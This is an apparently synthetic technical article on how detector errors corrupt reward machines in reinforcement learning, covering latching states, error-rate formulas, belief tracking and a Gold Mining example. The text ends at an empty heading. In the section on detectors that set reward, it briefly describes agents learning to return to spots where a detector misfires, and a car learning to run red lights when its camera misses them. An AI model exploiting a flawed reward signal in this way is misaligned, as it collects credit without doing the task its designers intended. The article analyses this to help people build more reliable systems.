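# How false and missed detections affect "eventually", "always" and ordered goals in reward machines

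## How a reward machine turns detections into reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The usual reward function depends only on a single step, meaning where the agent was, what it did, and where it ended up. Many tasks need a reward that also depends on earlier steps. In "Fetch coffee, then bring it to the office", the agent should be rewarded at the office door only if it has already picked up the coffee, which its location alone does not show. A reward machine is a finite automaton, often with only two or three states, that keeps track of this history. It changes state when certain events happen and gives the agent a reward that depends on the event and the state the machine was in.

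The machine has no access to the world except through a detector, a piece of software or hardware that reports which events are happening. Detectors make two kinds of mistake: they report things that are not so, and they miss things that are. One might expect the two to do about equal damage. In a reward machine they often don't, because many of its transitions run one way only. A single false report can put the machine in a state that no later report will bring it back from, while a missed event often gets another chance at the next step. (Often, but not always. Some rules turn the whole thing round.)

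### The definition, and one trace by hand

The idea dates from 2018, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give the tidier definition that later work builds on. It starts from a set P of propositions, statements that are true or false at the current step, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". A simple reward machine over P is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states, and every episode starts in one of them, u₀.
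- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U. The machine stops when it enters one.
- δᵤ takes the current state and the set σ of propositions true at this step, and returns the next state.
- δᵣ takes the same two inputs and returns a number, the reward.

In the general version, δᵣ takes only the state and returns a reward function rather than a number. After each move, the detector, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call a labelling function, takes the old situation, the action and the new situation and returns the set σ. Their definition assumes that σ contains exactly the true propositions. This is easy to arrange in a simulator. On a robot, the detector is a sensor, an image classifier or a vision-language model, and the assumption fails.

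The running example is a gridworld building with coffee machines, an office to deliver to, and decorations that break when the agent steps on them. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a short episode in the same building. The agent starts one cell to the right of a coffee machine, steps left, steps back, and walks down two cells to the office.

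| Step | Cell | Detector reports | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4,6) | nothing | no coffee yet | 0 |
| 1 | (3,6) | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| 2 | (4,6) | nothing | has coffee | 0 |
| 3 | (4,5) | nothing | has coffee | 0 |
| 4 | (4,4) | office | done | 1 |

The agent is in cell (4,6) at steps 0 and 2, but the right move is left at step 0 and down at step 2. It needs the machine state as well as its position to choose correctly, so agents trained with reward machines take both as input. This is also why a wrong machine state leads directly to wrong actions.

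If the agent skips the coffee and walks straight down from (4,6), and the detector wrongly reports coffee at (4,5), the machine moves to "has coffee". The next step brings the agent to the office, and the machine gives a reward of 1 even though the agent has no coffee. If the agent instead takes the proper route but the detector misses the coffee at step 1, the machine is still in its first state when the agent reaches the office, so the arrival changes nothing. But the episode is still running, so the agent can walk three cells back to the coffee machine and three cells to the office again. If the detector works this time, the agent gets the full reward six moves late.

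### Three machines, and why they latch

Three small machines are enough to show most of what detection errors do.

The reward machine for "eventually p" has two states, *waiting* and *done*. It stays in *waiting* until the detector first reports p. That report moves it to *done* and gives a reward of 1. The machine never leaves *done*.

The machine for "always not q" also has two states, *intact* and *broken*. It starts in *intact* and stays there until the detector reports q, then moves to *broken* and gives a penalty of, say, 1. Again, the machine cannot leave *broken*.

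"First a, then b" has three states: *start*, *halfway* and *done*. A report of a moves the machine from *start* to *halfway*, and a later report of b moves it to *done* and gives a reward of 1. A report of b in *start* has no effect. The coffee task has the same structure, plus an "always not" condition for the decorations. Breaking a decoration in either of the first two states ends the episode with no reward.

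*Done* and *broken* are absorbing states, which the machine cannot leave once it enters them. Transitions into them latch, meaning that later detections cannot undo them within the episode. The transition from *start* to *halfway* also latches because no edge leads back to *start*, although *halfway* is not absorbing.

This design follows from what "eventually" and "always" mean. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define a bad prefix of a rule as a finite sequence of steps that leads to a violation whatever happens afterwards. Every finite extension of a bad prefix is therefore also a bad prefix. For "always p", the bad prefixes are exactly the finite sequences with at least one step at which p fails. A good prefix is a finite sequence that guarantees the rule is satisfied whatever follows. For "eventually p", any finite sequence with a step at which p holds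 is a good prefix. A rule is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a bad prefix, and a co-safety property if every sequence that satisfies it has a good prefix.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart built monitors on these two notions in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. A monitor is an automaton that tracks a running system and outputs true after a good prefix, false after a bad one, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The states that output true or false are always trap states, as *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out, because every continuation of a good prefix is also good, and likewise for bad prefixes. Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification* that a true or false output is also permanent for an observer who sees only some of the propositions.

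Those proofs assume that whatever the observer detects is true. Bollig's observer may miss some of what happens, but it never detects something that didn't happen. Permanence is desirable when the input is correct, since a goal once reached stays reached. But the automaton treats a false reading the same way, so the error also becomes permanent.

De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, use four verdicts for finite sequences: permanently true, permanently false, temporarily true and temporarily false. An "always" that has held so far is only temporarily true, and an "eventually" still waiting for its event is only temporarily false. Both verdicts become final when the episode ends. In "eventually p", a missed detection can therefore be corrected only up to the last step, whereas a false positive of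 p becomes final at the step where it happens.

Some reward machines do not stay permanently in a state once they reach it. Toro Icarte and colleagues allow the set of terminal states, F, to be empty for tasks that never end. For example, if a machine gives reward for patrolling between two stops and then starts over, one false report may produce reward for a lap the agent did not complete, but the error does not carry over to the next lap. Bollig's classification contains a more extreme case, "p holds infinitely often", which no finite sequence can prove or disprove.

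### What each error does to each machine

At each step, a sensor reports a proposition that does not hold with probability α (a false positive) and fails to report one that does hold with probability β (a false negative). Parac and colleagues describe the same sensor by its specificity, 1 − α, and its sensitivity, 1 − β. Engineers usually estimate such rates from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Murray, 2021) uses that table to compute the probability that a car near a pedestrian satisfies a temporal rule, and shows how this probability changes with the classifier's precision and recall.

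| Machine | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually p | Pays for a goal the agent has not reached. Permanent. | The machine keeps waiting. A later correct reading repairs it, if p still holds or comes back in time. |
| Always not q | Records a violation that never happened. Permanent. | A real violation goes unrecorded, unless q lasts long enough for another reading. |
| First a, then b | False a: skips a stage, so that b alone now earns the reward. False b: no effect in *start*, unearned completion in *halfway*. | Missed a: the machine ignores a genuine b, and the agent must do both again. Missed b: the machine waits for another reading. |

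The right-hand column is milder mostly because of its "if" and "unless" clauses, which depend on the world rather than on the machine. A coffee machine stays where it is, so the detector can check again while the agent is next to it. A collision may last only one step. If the detector misses it, there is no second chance to detect it, *intact* remains at the end of the episode, and for anyone who cares about collisions this is clearly the worse of the two errors. Latching explains which mistakes the machine cannot recover from, but not how much a mistake matters to the people who wrote the rule.

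In the ordered machine, the effect of an error also depends on the current state. A false report of b is harmless in *start* but completes the task one transition later. Because the detector can err at every step, a longer episode makes a wrong transition more likely from any state where a single wrong reading can cause one.

### The wording decides which error is the dangerous one

In the examples so far, false positives caused the permanent errors, partly because of how the goals were phrased. "Always not collision" fails for good on one false report of "collision". "Always in lane" has the same two states and the same absorbing failure, but it moves to *broken* when the detector does *not* report "in lane". One missed detection is therefore enough to break it permanently, while a false positive can only hide a real departure from the lane. The same reversal can happen with "eventually".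 If an evacuation counts as complete as soon as the detector stops reporting "someone is in the building", one missed detection marks it complete while someone is still inside.

A proposition has positive polarity in a rule if the number of "not"s that apply to it is zero or even. "And", "or", "eventually", "always" and "until" preserve polarity, so changing a proposition with positive polarity from false to true at some step can never turn a kept rule into a broken one. A false positive can therefore only make the rule look better kept than it is, and a false negative can only make it look worse. Because of latching, false positives can cause a permanent error in "eventually", and false negatives can cause one in "always". Putting "not" in front of the proposition swaps the two.

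Whether a sensor error counts as a false positive or a false negative depends on how the proposition is named. If "in lane" is renamed "out of lane" and the sensor's output is inverted, the hardware is the same, but every false negative becomes a false positive, and α and β trade places. An analysis should therefore look for the transition from which the machine cannot return, and then for the reading that triggers it.

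Some rules have edges to both success and failure. Bauer and colleagues give the example "not p until init", which means that nothing of type p may happen before the program calls its initialisation function.

- A false report of p before the call breaks the rule for good.
- A false report of init settles the rule as satisfied for good, so that a real p afterwards no longer counts.
- A missed init does nothing at first, but then the next legitimate p looks like a violation, and that too is permanent.

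Kupferman and Vardi's example of a safety property, that every message received was previously sent, has the same weak point. If the log drops the "sent" event, the record of a proper delivery becomes a bad prefix. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) addresses this as a practical problem in software monitoring, where a monitor that treats an incomplete stream as complete may miss a violation or declare one that never occurred, even if there are no false reports.

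### A detector that pays and a detector that only informs

A detector can enter a reinforcement-learning system in two places, and the same error means something different in each.

In the original definition, one detector's output σ goes into both δᵤ, which sets the machine state, and δᵣ, which sets the reward. If the detector errs, the reward is wrong. Nothing in training contradicts the error, because the reward is the agent's evidence of what the task was. An agent that comes across a place where the detector tends to misfire gets rewarded there and learns to go back. If a false detection moves the machine into a terminal state, the episode ends immediately.

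*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates the real reward machine from the agent's estimate of its state. A true labelling function, which the agent never sees, drives the real machine and so determines the reward. The agent uses a second, fallible detector (an "abstraction model" in the paper's terms) only to estimate which state the real machine is in. The simplest method keeps one estimated state and updates it as though every detection were correct. One error then carries over into all later estimates, so the latching remains, but in the agent's beliefs. If a false detection of a moves the estimate to *halfway*, the agent will stop looking for a, go off to do b, and receive no reward.

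*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, an earlier paper by the same group (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), has an example that shows the difference. A self-driving car loses reward for running a red light, and slush covers its camera lens. In the paper's set-up, the penalty depends on the true colour of the light, so the car loses reward even when it runs a red light because of a bad reading. Over many episodes, it can learn not to trust a dirty lens. If the penalty instead depended on the camera's reading, the car would lose no reward when the camera missed a red light, and it would correctly learn that it can run red lights with a dirty lens without penalty.

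A theorem in the 2024 paper shows that when reward is computed from the true labels, replacing the agent's detector with a better or worse one does not change which behaviour is optimal. The detector's output is computed from what the agent has already observed, so it adds no information, and an ideal learner could do without it. A bad detector still makes the optimal behaviour harder to find. If reward is instead computed from the detector's output, a bad detector can change which behaviour is optimal, and a more capable learner will then only find the wrong behaviour sooner.

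Real systems also mix the two. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent always knows when an episode has ended, for instance because a human supervisor judges it, and that the main reward is reliable: 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a dead end, 0 otherwise. The agent uses the noisy detector to form a belief about the machine state, and that belief generates small extra rewards that guide learning, so detection errors affect only these extra rewards. Li and colleagues let the agent see true rewards only in training. Once deployed, the agent gets no reward that could reveal a false reading, so any caution about its detector must already be in the policy.

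## Error rates for "eventually", "always" and ordered goals over longer horizons

Suppose the detector's errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step does not change the odds of a mistake at the next. The machine is running "eventually p", and the agent never reaches p in an episode of T steps. Each reading is correct with probability 1 − α, so all T readings are correct with probability (1 − α)^T. The machine therefore pays for a goal the agent never reached with probability

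1 − (1 − α)^T.

A detector with α = 0.01 gives a false detection on one empty step in a hundred, on average. For an "eventually" goal, the chance of false credit is 63% over 100 empty steps and 99% over 500. Half of agents that do nothing will have received the reward by step 69.

The formula for "always not q" is the same. An agent that never touches q still ends up with a violation on its record with probability 1 − (1 − α)^T. Behaving well slowly is worse than behaving well quickly, because each additional step without q is another chance for a false report. (Strictly, T counts readings rather than steps. A rule that forbids ten hazards, each with its own detector at α = 0.001, also reaches 63% after 100 steps, because that makes 1,000 readings.)

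By contrast, the detector is less likely to miss p completely the longer p holds. If p holds for m steps in a row, the detector must miss it at every step, which has probability β^m. With β = 0.1 and m = 3, that is one in a thousand. Even a detector that misses half the time has only about a one in a thousand chance of completely missing an event that lasts ten steps.

The risk of a false positive grows with the number of steps before p comes true, while each step on which p holds gives the detector another chance to avoid a false negative. If p comes true after 40 steps and holds for three, a detector with a per-step false-positive rate of α = 0.01 and false-negative rate of β = 0.1 has a 33% chance of reporting p too early and a 0.1% chance of missing all three steps.

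### Goals with several stages

In "first a, then b", suppose the agent does neither. From *start*, only a false report of a moves the machine, and from *halfway*, only a false report of b does. If α is the same for both propositions, the machine advances with probability α at every step, and it reaches *done* if it advances at least twice. The probability of a wholly spurious completion is therefore

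1 − (1 − α)^T − Tα(1 − α)^(T−1),

where the subtracted terms are the chances of no advance and of exactly one. With three stages, the chance of exactly two advances comes off as well. For α = 0.01:

| Steps without any real event | One stage | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 40 | 33% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 7.9% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% | 88% |

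Extra stages reduce false completions a lot in short episodes and very little in long ones. While αT is well below 1, the chance of falsely detecting all k stages is roughly (αT)^k / k!, so each additional stage cuts it sharply. At 500 steps, the detector produces five false reports of each proposition on average, and a three-stage goal needs only three advances. A better detector also gives a larger proportional reduction for goals with more stages. At 100 steps, cutting α from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the false completion rate from 63% to 9.5% for one stage and from 7.9% to about 0.015% for three.

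False reports are more likely to replace one stage than the whole task. Suppose the agent ignores a, heads straight for b and arrives after 40 steps. There is a 33% chance that a false report of a has already moved the machine to *halfway*, in which case the real b earns the full reward if the detector recognises it. The chance that false reports complete both stages over the same 40 steps is 6.1%. An agent that does only the last stage will therefore receive the full reward more than five times as often as one that does nothing.

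### How good the detector has to be

The formula can also be solved for α. To keep false credit below 5% over 500 steps, α must be no more than 1 − 0.95^(1/500), or about 0.0001, which is one false report in roughly 10,000 empty steps. The limit rises to about 0.0007 for a two-stage goal and 0.0016 for a three-stage goal, if only false completion of the whole task matters. By comparison, β only has to stay under 0.37 to keep the chance of missing an event that lasts three steps below 5%.

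Checking whether a detector is this good also takes many readings. If α were 0.0001, a run of 30,000 independent empty readings would still contain no false report about 5% of the time. Having 95% confidence that α is below 0.0001 therefore requires about 30,000 such readings without an error.

Accuracy figures do not give α directly. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, had a language model write reward machines from task descriptions and used a vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B, as the detector. One of their test worlds, GeoGrid, is an 8 × 8 grid with coloured circles and triangles. The detector's accuracy on "the agent is on a circle" was 99.4%. But the agent was on a circle in only 4.3% of frames, and the detector's precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was 88.5%. Its recall, which is 1 − β, was 98.7%. If π is the share of steps on which a proposition holds, then

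α = recall × π × (1/precision − 1) / (1 − π),

which comes to about 0.006. The episodes in their dataset averaged 47 steps. Over that length, independent errors at this rate would give false credit for "eventually on a circle" about 24% of the time. On a harder proposition from a robotics simulator, "the drawer is open", the same formula gives an α of about 0.33. At that rate the length of the episode hardly matters.

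Parac and Ardon also ran an experiment that comes close to testing the independent-error formula. They flipped each of GeoGrid's true labels independently with probability ε, so α and β both equalled ε. The agent used hard tracking, which treats every reading as correct. In the Logic task, it had to visit all six objects in a fixed order of colours. In the Safety task, it had to visit a red, a blue and a green object while avoiding triangles.

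| Flip rate ε | Logic: episodes with a wrong machine state | 1 − (1 − ε)^30 | Safety: episodes with a wrong machine state | 1 − (1 − ε)^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 15% | 14% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.02 | 46% | 45% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 79% | 64% | 69% |

The exponents 30 and 23 are fitted, so only the curve's shape counts as evidence. It is right at the two lower rates and a little too steep at the highest. The exponents are surprisingly small, given that GeoGrid has five propositions and a 47-step episode therefore contains more than 200 readings. This is probably because most wrong readings occur when the machine has no edge for them, like a false b in *start*. The formula should use the number of readings that could move the machine, which can be far fewer than the detector makes.

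### Where missed detections are the larger risk

These results make false negatives preferable to false positives only if the event lasts or recurs. If it occurs for only one step, the probability of missing it, β^m, is just β. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.001, false credit then becomes as likely as a miss only after about 105 steps.

Another of Parac and Ardon's worlds, MiniWorld-Pickup, has events of this kind. The agent walks around a room picking up boxes and balls, and "a box was just picked up" holds only on the step where it happens. The object then disappears, so the agent can't repeat the pickup if the detector misses it. The published precision and recall give an α of about 0.0001 and a β of about 0.036 for this proposition. The dataset's episodes average 146 steps, so the chance of falsely reporting a box pickup somewhere in an episode is about 1.4%, while the chance of missing a real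 pickup is about 3.6%. One of the tasks forbids picking up boxes, so each missed box pickup in that task is a violation that is never detected.

The low α in that world owes something to how Parac and Ardon asked the question. They did not ask the model at every frame whether the agent had just picked up a box. They showed it the whole episode and asked at which frame each object disappeared, allowing one answer per object. They then trained a smaller detector on the answers and consulted it only when the agent took the pickup action. Both choices reduce the number of chances to be wrong. (Requiring repeated detections before the machine moves is another remedy, though a poor one for events that last a single step.)

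For rules that fail when a report is absent, α and β swap roles in the formulas. "Always in lane" fails falsely with probability 1 − (1 − β)^T, and a real departure lasting m steps goes undetected with probability α^m. A β of 0.1 is harmless when detecting a coffee machine that stays put, but it almost always causes a false failure of the lane rule within 100 steps. Even a β of 0.01 causes one 63% of the time over the same horizon.

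### Errors that repeat

These results depend heavily on detection errors being independent from step to step. At the opposite extreme, some hidden cause makes the detector either wrong at every step of an episode or right at every step. The chance of false credit is then α however long the episode runs, and the chance of a missed event is β however long the event lasts, so the asymmetry disappears. With β = 0.1, an event lasting three steps is missed 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as under independence.

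The chance of one or more false positives in T readings is at most αT, however the errors depend on each other. The chance of missing an event in all m readings where it is present can be far higher than β^m, so the only safe upper limit is β.

Most detectors fall between the extremes. Suppose a detector always misfires in 1% of places, because of a reflection or an object that looks like the goal, and works perfectly everywhere else. An agent that visits n different places then has a 1 − 0.99^n chance of a false detection, and staying in a place or returning to it adds no risk. If the agent spends 500 steps going back and forth among 20 places, the risk is 18%, rather than the 99% it would be if each step had an independent 1% chance of error.

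This 18% is an average over many possible buildings. In any one building, a fixed route either passes a bad place or doesn't, so the agent gets false credit in every episode or in none.

Repeated errors also mislead an agent that tracks probabilities. In an example from Li and colleagues, a mining robot believes that a cell has a 0.3 chance of containing gold. If it digs there k times and treats the digs as independent, its belief that it now has gold rises to 1 − 0.7^k, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.83 after five. The true chance stays at 0.3, since every dig in that cell gives the same result.

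The way a detector is run can also make its errors correlated. In the robotics simulator, Parac and Ardon gave the vision-language model only every tenth frame and interpolated the labels in between. One wrong answer can affect a stretch of steps, and a brief event can fall entirely between two sampled frames.

*The missing link* (2021), a framework for arguing that an automated car's perception system is safe, deals with the same difficulty. In its example, a car repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, so it gets the vehicle's speed wrong and turns left in front of it. A sequence of bad frames causes the harm, but tests measure errors frame by frame. The framework converts the per-frame error rate into a rate of harmful sequences, using a separate expression for each driving condition because conditions such as rain or snow can change how the errors combine. Two detectors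 with the same per-frame error rate could have quite different chances of causing that left turn.

Monitoring can be more accurate when the shared cause of measurement errors is known. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (2026) considers a sensor with an unknown calibration error that is the same for all its measurements. In one example, the first measurement implies that this error is positive, which conflicts with the fifth. A monitor that gives each measurement a separate margin of error does not detect the conflict and accepts the rule as satisfied.

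### One Markov chain for the world, the detector and the machine

The closed formulas cover an agent that does nothing, or one event at a known time. A real agent moves around, and its actions depend on its estimate of the machine state. The general method is to model the whole system as one Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one.

Each state of the chain is a triple (x, u, û). Here x is the state of the world, u is the machine state that correct labels would have produced, and û is the state that the detector's reports have produced. One step of the chain goes as follows:

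1. The policy chooses an action from x and û.
2. The world moves to x′ with its usual probability.
3. The true labels at x′ move u to u′.
4. The detector makes a report, with a probability taken from its confusion matrix for those true labels, and the report moves û to û′. If several reports lead to the same û′, their probabilities add up.

We treat every triple in which û is *done* or *broken* as absorbing. Let Q be the matrix of one-step probabilities of moving among the other triples, and R the matrix for moving from those to absorbing ones. The probabilities of absorption within T steps are the entries of (I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(T−1))R. With no time limit, they are the entries of (I − Q)^(−1)R, if every triple can reach an absorbing one. For a given starting triple, the probability of false credit is the sum of the entries for absorbing triples where û is *done* and u is not. For the idle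 agent in "eventually p", Q is 1 − α and R is α, so this probability is again 1 − (1 − α)^T.

A slightly less idle agent shows what the chain adds. Suppose it wanders about and has a 0.01 chance of coming across p at each step, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.1. Both u and û begin in *waiting*. They can leave that pair in three ways:

- The agent finds p and the detector reports it, with probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.
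- The agent finds p and the detector misses it, with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- The agent does not find p but the detector reports it, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

The probability of false credit is 0.0099 / 0.0199, or about 50%. With α = 0.001 it would be 9%. How often the event occurs matters as much as α here because, by Bayes' rule, a report of a rarer event is more likely to be false.

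Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray build a chain of this kind for their car approaching a pedestrian. The algorithm goes through every combination of position and speed. For each label the classifier might return, it looks up what the controller would do and adds the label's probability to the resulting transition. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the chain satisfies a logical rule.

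In one case the car starts at speed 10 and can change its speed by only one unit per step. To stop beside the pedestrian, it needs nine consecutive readings of "pedestrian" or "object", either of which makes it brake, followed by one of "pedestrian". The classifier outputs "pedestrian" or "object" with probability 12/15 and "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, so the car stops in the right place with probability (12/15)^9 × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895, apparently a slipped decimal point.) Taking ten readings doesn't help this car, because a single "empty" reading makes it miss the right stopping place. A car limited to speed 1 can stop in one step and does much better with the same classifier.

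The example also includes rules against stopping when nobody is there. Tuning the classifier for recall makes the car stop more often both when a pedestrian is there and when nobody is, and tuning for precision does the reverse. Neither setting is best for all the rules, which is a good reason to calculate the result for the whole system.

The method also assumes that errors are independent, since it draws a new label from the confusion matrix at every step. When errors share a cause, the usual fix is to include that cause in x, which makes the chain larger but doesn't change the calculation. For example, if slush on the lens makes errors persist, x can record whether the lens is dirty, with a separate confusion matrix for each condition.

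### Episodes that never end

With no time limit, the idle agent in "eventually p" receives false credit with probability 1 if α is above zero and probability 0 if α is zero. The probability is therefore the same for a detector that errs once in a billion readings as for one that errs every other time.

This jump comes from the objectives. "Eventually" and "always" are operators of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about sequences, normally ones that never end. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) illustrate the problem in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* with a choice between two actions. The first keeps the agent in a good state with probability p₁ at each step, the second with probability p₂, and the goal is "always good". If p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0.9999, the first action is certain to succeed and the second is certain to fail eventually. If p₁ is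 also 0.9999, both are certain to fail eventually. No finite number of trials can reliably distinguish 1 from every value just below it, so a learner can't be sure of choosing well. The randomness in their example is in the world rather than in a detector, but α enters the chain in the same way, as a small probability of moving to a state with no way out.

Their remedy is a variant called geometric LTL, in which each operator has a constant chance of expiring at every step. Say that "always" survives each step with probability μ. If a false report breaks the rule with probability α per step, then the probability S of getting through the whole period without one satisfies S = (1 − α)(1 − μ + μS), which gives

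S = (1 − α)(1 − μ) / (1 − μ(1 − α)).

With μ = 0.99, the rule lasts 100 steps on average, and α = 0.01 makes S about 0.50. The risk of false failure is then about 50%, compared with 63% for a fixed period of 100 steps. More importantly, the jump has disappeared. When α is close to 0, S falls by about α/(1 − μ), which is α multiplied by the average length of the period. Discounting, the usual practice of giving later rewards less weight, has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 and α = 0.01, the false reward an idle agent can expect from "eventually p" is worth about half as much as an immediate one, even if the episode never ends.

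In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that an LTL objective can be learned with a guarantee of near-optimal behaviour, after a number of samples that doesn't depend on the environment's unknown probabilities, if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether a sequence satisfies the objective. "Eventually p" and "always not q" don't meet this condition.

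The proof uses two worlds. In each, the agent waits in one state and has two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p per attempt, and the other leads to a trap with the same probability. The worlds differ only in which action leads to the goal, so the agent can only guess until it has seen one of these transitions. Its chance of having seen one after N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the false-credit formula with p in place of α. To choose correctly with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.05, that means about 230 samples if p is 0.01 and about 23,000 if p is 0.0001, and the number grows without limit as p shrinks. Yang and colleagues ran several published learning algorithms while lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001, and the algorithms needed more samples as p fell.

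They also list ways around this problem. An algorithm can give a guarantee if it is told the smallest nonzero transition probability in advance. For a detector, that would mean knowing the smallest nonzero value α could have. A simpler way is to give the task a deadline. "p holds for 100 steps" is learnable, unlike "p always holds", because a small error in a probability can change the result only by a limited amount over 100 steps.

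## Gold Mining: one false detection ends the search

The error-rate formulas take the agent's route as given, but a learning agent chooses its route. If its detector is wrong in one place, training can lead the agent there. This happens in Li and colleagues' Gold Mining Problem, a toy task on a grid of sixteen cells.

### The map and the machine

A mining robot has to dig up at least one piece of gold and take it to a depot in the bottom-left corner of a four-by-four grid. At each step it moves to a neighbouring cell or digs. The rightmost column holds the gold. Two cells in the second column hold iron pyrite, or fool's gold, which is worthless. The robot always knows its position and always recognises the depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from pyrite, even after digging. All it has is a fixed number for each cell, its degree of belief that a dig there yields gold. Li and colleagues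 print the full set of numbers on their conference poster:

| Cells | What they hold | Belief in gold | Answer with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four in the last column | Gold | 0.8 | Gold |
| One in the second column | Pyrite | 0.6 | Gold (wrong) |
| Another in the second column | Pyrite | 0.3 | No gold |
| The other ten | Nothing | 0 | No gold |

The reward machine has three states, *searching*, *has gold* and *done*, and three edges that change the state:

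- From *searching*, digging up gold leads to *has gold* and pays nothing.
- From *searching*, arriving at the depot leads to *done* and pays nothing.
- From *has gold*, arriving at the depot leads to *done* and pays 1.

Separately from the machine, every move costs 0.02, so the robot has a reason to keep its trips short. Digging costs nothing but time.

If the robot reaches the depot without gold, the edge from *searching* to *done* ends the episode, so it cannot return to look for more. In the coffee task, an agent that reached the office without coffee could still go back and fetch some.

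The true labels drive this machine and set the reward. The robot never sees the machine's state, so it has to estimate it.

### Three ways to track the state

Hard tracking turns the belief for each dig into a yes or a no and updates its single estimated state, û, on that answer:

ûₜ = δᵤ(ûₜ₋₁, σ̂ₜ),

where σ̂ₜ is the set of propositions that the detector reports at step t. (Li and colleagues call this method Thresholding in 2022 and Naive in 2024.) With a cut-off of 0.5, the answer is right in 15 of the 16 cells. The exception is the pyrite cell at 0.6. One dig there moves û to *has gold*, and since no edge leads back to *searching*, û stays wrong until the episode ends.

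Independent belief updating keeps a probability for every machine state. At each step, it considers every earlier state u′ and every set of propositions σ that might now hold, and passes the probability of each combination on to the state it leads to:

ũₜ(u) = Σ ũₜ₋₁(u′) · P(σ), summed over all pairs (u′, σ) for which δᵤ(u′, σ) = u.

P(σ) is the probability that the detector gives to σ at this step. Before the robot reaches the depot, only *searching* and *has gold* are possible, and the rule becomes very simple. If b is the probability of *has gold*, a dig in a cell with belief p changes it to b + (1 − b)p. After k digs in the same cell, starting from b = 0, the probability is

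1 − (1 − p)^k.

This is where the 1 − 0.7^k for the 0.3 cell comes from. Ten digs there raise the belief to 0.97, although each dig brings up the same pyrite. Hard tracking does better at this cell because 0.3 is below the cut-off, so û stays at *searching* however often the robot digs.

The probability of *has gold* also can't fall before the robot reaches the depot, again because the machine has no edge back. An example from Parac and colleagues shows how much this matters. Their coffee sensor has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, and 2 of the building's 108 cells have a coffee machine, so a single report of coffee gives a belief of 0.65. If the agent stays put and gets the same report twice more, independent updating raises the belief to 0.96.

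Suppose instead that the sensor reports coffee once and then reports nothing for two steps in the same cell. If its errors are independent, the chance of a coffee machine there is about 0.0002 by Bayes' rule, but independent updating leaves the agent's belief that it has coffee at 0.65. A probabilistic tracker can therefore also retain a false detection, though only partly.

Parac and colleagues still use independent updating, and report that its overconfidence made little practical difference in their experiments. This is probably because their simulated sensors mostly err at random, so there is no fixed spot where the agent can collect false evidence. Parac and Ardon use a belief update that accounts for each detector's true- and false-positive rates. This helps when a detector is known to be unreliable, but the rates are averages for a whole proposition, so the update would not identify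 one bad cell.

History-based tracking predicts the machine state from everything the robot has seen and done so far, hₜ:

ũₜ = M(hₜ).

In Temporal Dependency Modelling, as Li and colleagues call the method, M is usually a neural network that learns from episodes labelled with the true machine state. They didn't need a network for Gold Mining, where they used independent belief updating and added the rule that only the first dig in each cell counts. Five digs at the 0.3 cell then leave the belief at 0.3. One dig in each of two gold cells raises it to 0.96, which is correct if the cells are independent. The rule works because the robot can keep a list of the cells it has dug. In a task with infinitely many situations, some of them nearly the same, the robot can't keep such a list, so the larger experiments train a network.

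The added rule does not improve the detector. After digging at the 0.6 cell, the history-based robot assigns probability 0.6 to having gold, although it has none. Because it is still uncertain, it has a reason to keep looking.

### What each robot should do next

A short calculation shows how these beliefs lead to different actions. Suppose the robot has just dug once in the 0.6 cell. It can go to the depot, dig the same hole again, or walk two columns across to the gold, dig there once and walk back. The trip to the gold column takes four moves and a dig. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Li and colleagues use, a robot that took its belief at face value would expect roughly the following, leaving aside the walk home that all three plans share:

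| Tracking method | Go to the depot now | Dig here again, then go | Dig in the gold column, then go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Independent updating | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| History-based | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| True outcome | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

With hard tracking, the robot prefers to leave at once. With independent updating, a second dig in the same hole is slightly better than a trip to the gold, and digging there remains worthwhile up to the fifth dig, when the belief reaches 0.99. Only the history-based robot prefers the gold column.

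Once there, the robot would also have reason to dig in more than one cell. The depot is in the bottom row, so walking down the gold column brings the robot closer to it, and each extra dig adds only one step of discounting. If the cells are on its way, digging in three of them is best according to the calculation. On this map the first dig is always enough, but the robot doesn't have that information.

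### What they learned to do

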